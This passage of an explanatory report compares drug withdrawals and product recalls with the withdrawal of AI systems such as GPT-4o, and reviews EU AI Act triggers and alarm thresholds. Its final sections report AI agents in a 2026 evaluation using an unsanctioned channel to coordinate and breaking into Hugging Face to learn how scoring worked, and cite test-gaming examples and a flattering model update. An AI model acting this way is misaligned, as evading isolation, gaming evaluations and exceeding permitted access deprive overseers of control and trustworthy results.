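Those figures alone do not rule out that people switched to another poison. *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) therefore also tracked other painkillers. Doctors prescribed more of several of these, but deaths from them changed little apart from a small rise for oxycodone. The researchers estimated about 500 fewer suicides from co-proxamol over six years. Most of the substitutes were less deadly in overdose, and the phase-out gave doctors time to choose them.

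Ireland withdrew the same drug in one step in January 2006. Hospital visits for overdoses involving it were 84 per cent lower over the next three years than over the previous three, while sales of similar prescription painkillers rose by 48 per cent between 2005 and 2006. The fall was larger than in Britain, but this does not settle whether a sudden or a gradual withdrawal works better, because the Irish figure is for hospital visits and the British one is for deaths, and the British figure includes years when patients could still get the drug.

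Sometimes the substitute has to be withdrawn too. After rofecoxib left the Australian market in 2004, doctors prescribed 60 per cent more meloxicam, an older painkiller. From 2006 they took up lumiracoxib, a new drug related to rofecoxib, even faster, and Australia withdrew it in 2007 because of liver damage.

### Products that stay in use

Many countries keep drugs that others have withdrawn. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* compared the Oxford list of withdrawn drugs with 137 countries' official lists of priority medicines. All but one of those lists included at least one drug that another country had withdrawn or refused, and the median list had five. Eleven of the drugs had been withdrawn worldwide. Syria's list still included rofecoxib, and 39 countries listed thioridazine, an antipsychotic that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

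These figures overstate the problem somewhat. Some lists were out of date. Venezuela's dated from 2004, the year before thioridazine's withdrawal. A listed drug may also go unused, and a withdrawal elsewhere may have been a mistake. Bangladesh banned the antibiotic neomycin in 1982, for instance, but the researchers think it may still be a reasonable choice for the 105 countries that list it. They left out fenoterol, which 31 countries list, because regulators had revoked its approval for only one use.

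Recalled goods also remain in people's homes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission said in 2017 that companies had corrected about 65 per cent of recalled units overall, but only about 6 per cent of those already in consumers' hands. Warehouses and shops return their stock quickly, whereas few buyers of a cheap toy or appliance register it, hear about the recall and claim a refund. Fewer dangerous units remain in use than the 6 per cent suggests, since many people throw a broken or recalled item away without telling anyone. But some people keep using recalled products. The eight people who developed eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome after January 1990 had all kept taking L-tryptophan despite the recall and the warnings.

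### The removal and return of GPT-4o

A provider can switch off a hosted model at once, but users can push it to reverse the decision, as happened to OpenAI in August 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT with almost no notice. It had rolled back an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that April, but it presented the August change as an upgrade, not as a safety measure. Users protested under the slogan "#keep4o", and within days paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again.

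In a 2026 study, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found two main kinds of loss. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Abruptly taking away users' choice helped turn these private complaints into a campaign. The posts came from people upset enough to write them, so they show why users objected but not how many did.

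In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Only paying subscribers could choose the model, so its share among people who had the option was higher. Of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in October 2025, 0.1 per cent would be 800,000 people. By the time of the announcement, several families were suing the company over deaths and mental breakdowns that they blamed on GPT-4o.

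Users' attachment to a model makes the net benefit of withdrawing it harder to judge. Losing a companion hurts the person who loses it, and a sudden loss may be dangerous for someone already in distress. But people also grow attached to a model that flatters them, so their loyalty is poor evidence that it was good for them. The outcome also depends on what users switch to, as it did with zomepirac. OpenAI can check whether former GPT-4o users show fewer signs of distress when they talk to its newer models, but it cannot observe those who moved to another company's companion app. The New Jersey researchers had the same problem with painkillers that patients bought without a prescription.

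### Copies of open-weight models

Copies of an open-weight model survive its withdrawal and multiply. Anyone with a copy can retrain it for a special purpose, compress it to run on a laptop, or merge it with another model, then publish the result under a new name.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after it was withdrawn. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in the data set used to train it, and urged websites to stop distributing versions that lacked safeguards. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of the model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, without publicly explaining why. Users had already saved the files, and other copies soon appeared on the same site.

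Businesses can find it nearly as hard as enthusiasts do to give up a model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models, and that removing them later would take years. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairs' examples. The chairs have a reason to stress the difficulty, because they want to discourage companies from adopting these models. But their warning is plausible, since a company would have to find every product that uses the model, choose a replacement, repeat any custom training and test everything again.

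### What an AI system leaves behind

A withdrawn system can still affect decisions even when no copy of it is running. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) sorts what remains into six kinds and suggests a question for detecting each.

| What remains | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Distrust | Are outsiders still sceptical of the institution, even if the system never affected them? |
| Unassigned responsibility | Can the institution name someone who must put things right? |
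| Lost skills | Could staff do the task competently without the system? |
| Contaminated data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Altered procedures | Does the workflow still assume the system's outputs exist? |
| Unrepaired harm | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? |

When an agency switches off a scoring tool, its staff take over, and they may judge cases worse than they did before the tool arrived. This loss of skill is a form of the substitution problem. The old tool's faults can also pass to the next system if a developer trains it on records the old one labelled.

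Frimpong's two cases do not support this equally. From 2014 to 2017 Amazon developed a tool that scored job applicants, and it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon gave up on it, though a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018. Frimpong suggests that recruiters may have kept habits they formed while using the tool, but concedes that this is an inference with no published evidence behind it.

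From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth-protection services took children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Nearly all of this harm came from using the algorithm and from officials who trusted it. Withdrawing it stopped new accusations but did not help families already in debt.

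Frimpong proposes a checklist for shutting down a system, which includes archiving its past decisions and naming an officer responsible for repairs. Frimpong admits that few organisations would volunteer to compile evidence against themselves, and expects the checklist to work only if regulators or large customers require it.

### Reintroduction

Sweden let the painkiller metamizole back on the market in 1995, 21 years after withdrawing it, because newer studies had suggested that the risk of a dangerous white blood cell disorder was much smaller than feared. It withdrew the drug again in 1999. Karin Hedenmalm and Olav Spigset later estimated from the Swedish reports that about 1 in 1,400 patients treated outside hospital had developed the disorder, compared with about 1 in 31,000 in hospital. The drug's return harmed some patients, but it was sold under its own name in a country that collected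 reports of side effects, so the regulator could recognise the old danger and act within four years.

The Los Angeles police, who had helped develop the crime prediction program PredPol, stopped using it in April 2020, citing the pandemic's strain on their budget. Campaigners had long accused the program of directing officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Santa Cruz, another early customer, banned predictive policing that June. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, which made the product harder to trace, and kept selling to other forces. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of the program's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime.

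Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, took on its engineers and some of its customers. A police force searching an incident database for either company would have missed most of the complaints unless it also knew to search for PredPol.

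## Rules and proposals for when an AI product must be withdrawn

OpenAI and Character.AI decided what they would not tolerate in their chatbots only after problems had started. Lawmakers, researchers and some AI developers have tried to set such limits in advance, but most of their rules still leave someone to judge when a repair is no longer enough.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, distinguishes withdrawals from recalls. Under Article 3, in the European Commission's published text, a withdrawal is any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after "deployers" have received it. A company that closes a chatbot overnight is therefore recalling it in the Act's sense. Read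 literally, however, the definition of a recall doesn't cover a chatbot used only by people at home, because the Act doesn't count private, non-professional users as deployers.

The EU AI Act's main duty to act is in Article 20, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or serves as a safety component in a regulated product. A provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. But the provider decides whether to fix the system or withdraw it, and the article gives no test for that decision.

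Under Article 83, a national authority that finds a high-risk system without its safety marking or its entry in the EU database gives the provider a deadline to fix this. If the provider misses it, the authority can have the system withdrawn or recalled. This may turn out to be one of the more usable triggers, because a missing marking or entry is far easier to prove than a harm.

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, which under the Act include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, companies must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, 10 days if it may have caused a death, and two days for widespread infringements. American makers of household goods have 24 hours to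 report. A national authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, according to the law firm Freshfields. Drug withdrawals have typically come years after the first report, but the measures required within seven days can be much milder than a withdrawal, since EU product law reserves withdrawal and recall for serious risks that nothing else would remove.

The European Commission itself oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it may ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it asks a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger on a European scale. The article requires only that a request for withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", which is a looser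 condition even though withdrawal is a more drastic measure. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and can close the case by making the provider's own promises binding, so a negotiated fix is more likely than a withdrawal.

The Commission's AI Office also supervises most products whose maker built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and AI systems embedded in the largest online platforms, such as Grok on X. If a national authority asks it to act on one of these, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Of the six chatbot and generative AI cases from 2025 and 2026, only Character.AI's took more than four months from the first alarm to a decision.

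Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the ban covers tools built for the purpose and general tools that foreseeably and reproducibly make such images without adequate safeguards. When users get around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable steps to correct the fault. A rule like this would have legally required X to fix Grok's image editor in January 2026. But it would not have covered every complaint, because pictures edited to show a real woman in underwear fall outside the ban unless they expose intimate parts or show explicit acts.

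| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | The system is built for this, or foreseeably does it without adequate safeguards | The provider may not put it on the market | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Article 93 | The Commission thinks a measure necessary and appropriate | A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
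| Article 20 | The provider has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules | Immediate repair, withdrawal, disabling or recall | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73 (incident reports) | A serious incident with a high-risk system | A report within 2 to 15 days | In practice waits for the high-risk rules |

The dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The later date for Article 20 applies to AI inside regulated products. Parliament and member states postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These sections contain Article 20 and the definition of "high-risk", so the duty to report incidents applies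 to little until they take effect.

### Deployment Corrections

In 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed a four-stage plan for developers who keep control of their models. They based its structure on how companies respond to cyberattacks.

In the preparation stage, a developer lists specific threats and sets a threshold and a planned response for each. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that makes biological weapons easier to design. The threshold is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless agent that requires the same skills to design. The response is an emergency meeting to decide whether to limit the model to approved safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older one. The developer also settles in advance who may make such decisions. One option is to spread the authority widely, as Toyota did by letting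 any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord.

The developer then monitors the released model by continuing to test it, scanning its inputs and outputs, and collecting reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Staff sort the alarms into real incidents, harmless events and false alarms. People start to ignore alarms when too many are false, so the paper recommends a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

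During execution, the developer tells the authorities and other companies whose models may have the same fault, contains the damage, and looks for the root cause. If one person is misusing the model, blocking their account may be enough. Customers who depend on the model for safety switch to a backup. Recovery, the last stage, includes the repair, outside testing, refunds and a review of why the preparation missed the problem. The proposed bar for bringing back a model that has shown it can fail catastrophically is "extremely high".

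One invented case shows how much a threshold depends on what the developer can see. At one in the morning, a model starts hijacking other users' requests, and 15 per cent of answers are wrong. An automatic limit shuts off most access when users mark 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, but people see only about a tenth of the wrong answers because the rest go to software. If the limit counts all answers, users can mark at most 1.5 per cent of them at that point, and the limit cannot take effect until about 30 per cent are wrong, which takes another hour. The chief executive and the security chief are asleep, so the leader of the night team then orders a full shutdown, as the written plan allows.

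O'Brien and colleagues do not specify in their proposal where real thresholds should lie, and they list when automatic corrections should trigger as an open research problem. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, also calls for thresholds without specifying any.

### What companies have promised

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, contained one of the more specific promises. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. The promise had no deadline, and Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

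The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly covers the stages before a withdrawal could become necessary. It requires the company to have safeguards in place before it releases a model with "high" capability in a dangerous field, and during development if the capability is "critical". The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provided for safety reviews after release that could lead to stronger safeguards, which is a commitment to repair a model rather than withdraw it.

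The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, is more direct. It commits signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks on a European scale are unacceptable. Each company defines acceptable risk for itself, so an outsider would find it hard to prove a breach.

These promises all concern what a model could do or how risky the company judges it to be, and none requires withdrawal once a certain number of people have been harmed. A product like Character.AI's, whose alleged harm came from ordinary conversation rather than dangerous technical skill, could stay below a capability threshold indefinitely.

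Companies already use many of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues described, whether or not they took them from the paper. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions, which is a capability restriction, and Anthropic used an older model for blocked Fable 5 requests, which is the kind of fallback the paper recommends.

### Setting a threshold in advance

Suppose a chatbot provider receives an average of two reports of serious harm a week and decides to act in any week that brings seven or more. If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of exactly k reports in a week follows the Poisson formula, e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. With an average of two, the chance of six or fewer reports is 99.55 per cent, so 0.45 per cent of weeks bring seven or more even when the average rate has not changed. The chance of at least one such false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9955^52, or 21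 per cent.

If an update makes the chatbot more dangerous and the average doubles to four reports a week, seven or more reports will arrive in 11 per cent of weeks. The provider will then wait about nine weeks on average (1 divided by 0.11) for the alarm. If the average triples to six, the chance rises to 39 per cent a week and the average wait falls to about two and a half weeks.

| Provider acts at | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average wait if reports double | Average wait if reports triple |
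|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reports | 94% | 2.7 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 6 reports | 58% | 4.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 7 reports | 21% | 9.0 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 8 reports | 6% | 19.6 weeks | 3.9 weeks |

Raising the threshold from seven to eight removes most of the false alarms, but it then takes more than twice as long to detect a doubling of the report rate. A fault that doubles the rate can also do more damage before anyone acts than one that triples it. At a threshold of seven, a doubling produces about 18 extra reports before the alarm and a tripling about 10. If only 6 per cent of cases reach the provider, the typical figure in studies of drug reactions, those 18 reports represent about 300 extra cases.

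The provider can improve on this by counting over a longer period. If it acts on 15 or more reports in a four-week block, the yearly chance of a false alarm is still about 20 per cent. A doubling that starts with a new block takes about six weeks to detect instead of nine, but a tripling takes four weeks instead of two and a half. A provider worried about both could use both rules and accept more false alarms.

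The right threshold depends on what action it triggers. A false alarm about once in four years does little harm if it only starts an investigation, but a lot if it shuts down a service that hospitals use. The threshold also depends on how severe the suspected harm is. Onakpoya and colleagues suggested in 2015 that regulators apply a looser statistical test when the suspected harm is death, using a 90 per cent confidence interval instead of the usual 95. For a harmless drug, that doubles the chance of a false warning from 2.5 to 5 per cent.

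The main argument for a fixed threshold is that a company sets it before knowing how much money a withdrawal will cost. In the model of Mao, Dong and Lee, a firm delays withdrawal as long as another week of sales is worth more than the risk, and an earlier public commitment limits its freedom to do so. Outsiders can also check whether the company kept to the threshold.

A raw count of serious reports rises with the number of users, so the threshold should be a rate per million conversations. The rate still depends on which reports staff class as serious, and a manager who wants to stay below the threshold can class fewer reports that way. A threshold also cannot cover a harm that nobody thought to count. Before OpenAI's April 2025 launch, its only warning was that some testers felt the model was slightly off.

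O'Brien and colleagues would therefore keep a manual trigger alongside the automatic ones. A sensible way to combine them is to let staff restrict a product at any time and, when a threshold is crossed, to require the company to either restrict the product or publish its reasons for not doing so.

### The Oxford algorithm

Drug regulators, too, have lacked settled criteria for withdrawal, as Onakpoya and colleagues observed in their 2015 review. One proposal came from Jeffrey Aronson, a member of that Oxford group, who published a decision procedure with two colleagues in 2009. It asks four questions about a newly suspected serious reaction:

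1. Can doctors identify the people who are susceptible to it?
2. Is there an adequate way to monitor patients for it?
3. Is there an adequate way to prevent it?
4. Does the drug do more good than harm across the people who take it?

The answers point to one or more of four actions: leave the choice to informed patients, add a caution to the label, tell doctors which patients must not be given the drug, or revoke the licence.

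In *Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths* (2017), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson applied the procedure to 83 drugs that regulators or makers had withdrawn after deaths at non-overdose doses. They judged 80 of the withdrawals (96 per cent) justified. For 62 of the 83 drugs (75 per cent), revocation was the only action the procedure suggested. For another 17 it allowed revocation or something milder, and the researchers counted these withdrawals as justified too. The last of the 80 was the anaesthetic propofol, which they rated as needing only a warning against use in certain patients.

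One of the three withdrawals they judged unjustified was that of clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells. Doctors can detect that reaction with blood tests, and the benefit to patients was large. Troglitazone failed on all four questions, which fits the FDA's finding that liver tests had not protected patients.

The procedure leaves room for opinion, because the same answers can lead to different ratings. Mibefradil, sorivudine and terfenadine were all dangerous to people who took certain other medicines, and the study's table answers "no" to the other three questions for each. Yet the researchers rated mibefradil for revocation, sorivudine for revocation or patient choice, and terfenadine for revocation or a caution. The procedure also assumes that the drug caused the harm, which is often disputed. Later studies confirmed a link for 52 of the 83 drugs, but most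 of those studies appeared after the withdrawal. Because the sample contains only withdrawn drugs, the study cannot show how many useful drugs the procedure would have removed.

The four questions suit AI products better than a bare count because answering them shows whether something short of withdrawal would work. At Character.AI, the susceptible group was minors, and the company said filters might not be enough to protect them. If adults benefit, the answers support excluding only minors, as the company did. Copies of an open-weight model remain available after any withdrawal, so monitoring and prevention would usually fail, as would revoking the licence. For such a model, the questions would be more useful before release than after.

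### Recall as a model for AI regulation

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that American legislators should treat AI companion bots, which simulate friendship or romance, as a public health problem. It describes three layers of harm: missing safeguards, addictive design, and disruption of social skills, particularly in children. Laws that address all three usually restrict children's access, and opponents attack them as bans. Brookings would call them recalls, because they take a product off the market until its maker redesigns it. It would also require the maker to prove that the product is safe before it returns.

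Brookings's strongest argument is about incentives. A company that makes its bot less engaging loses users to rivals, so none wants to go first, but a rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. Brookings also holds that most recalls are voluntary, and that the power to order one works mainly because companies know it could be used. Character.AI's history is consistent with this. It ended open-ended chat for minors while a ban was still only a bill, though it also faced lawsuits from families.

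The bills that Brookings has in mind differ from a car recall, which normally starts when the regulator or the maker identifies a defect in a particular model. They would take a whole class of product away from children without a finding against any one bot. This is closer to drug licensing, where the maker has the burden of proof. That may be the right approach for a harm that builds up over years and is hard to trace, but supporters would still have to defend it as licensing, not as a recall.

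In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts argues against a common kind of proposal for advanced AI, in which a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and releases it if it passes. Korzekwa objects that tests cannot yet show how an advanced system will behave after release. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another, simulated organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there, which hid the trait that the researcher was trying to eliminate.

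Within the product model, this objection undermines approval before launch and Brookings' demand that a maker prove a bot safe before its return. But it strengthens the case for being able to withdraw a product, because the less a developer can learn from tests, the more it will learn from use.

Korzekwa also objects that an AI system can do harm before anyone releases it. A faulty brake line endangers the public only when the car is on the road, but an AI system under development could copy itself, manipulate staff or break into other computers. When Korzekwa wrote this, the examples of such behavior came mostly from games and simulations.

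In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

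No rule about withdrawing products could have prevented this, because the agents were working for OpenAI's own evaluators and ending sales to customers would not have stopped the test. The AI Act may not cover such testing either, since its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the Act does not cover it. Reuters reported in December that the Commission was nevertheless planning a formal investigation of OpenAI. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

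The break-in therefore supports Korzekwa's second objection, but only against a policy that relies on product rules alone. Korzekwa accepts that such rules may be useful alongside others, and their defenders do not claim more. In a 2024 summary of the proposal by O'Brien and colleagues, the lead author called it "not a silver bullet", and the original paper calls prevention the best cure. Withdrawal remains the right tool for harms like those alleged against Character.AI, which came from customers using a product as its maker intended.

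Some withdrawal measures would also work inside a laboratory. A developer can set triggers for its own tests, name the people who may stop them, and shut down an unreleased model. For events that should never happen, a single occurrence can be the trigger. An alarm on the first message between supposedly isolated agents might have stopped the July evaluation before the attack, if someone had been watching the traffic and had the authority to end the test.
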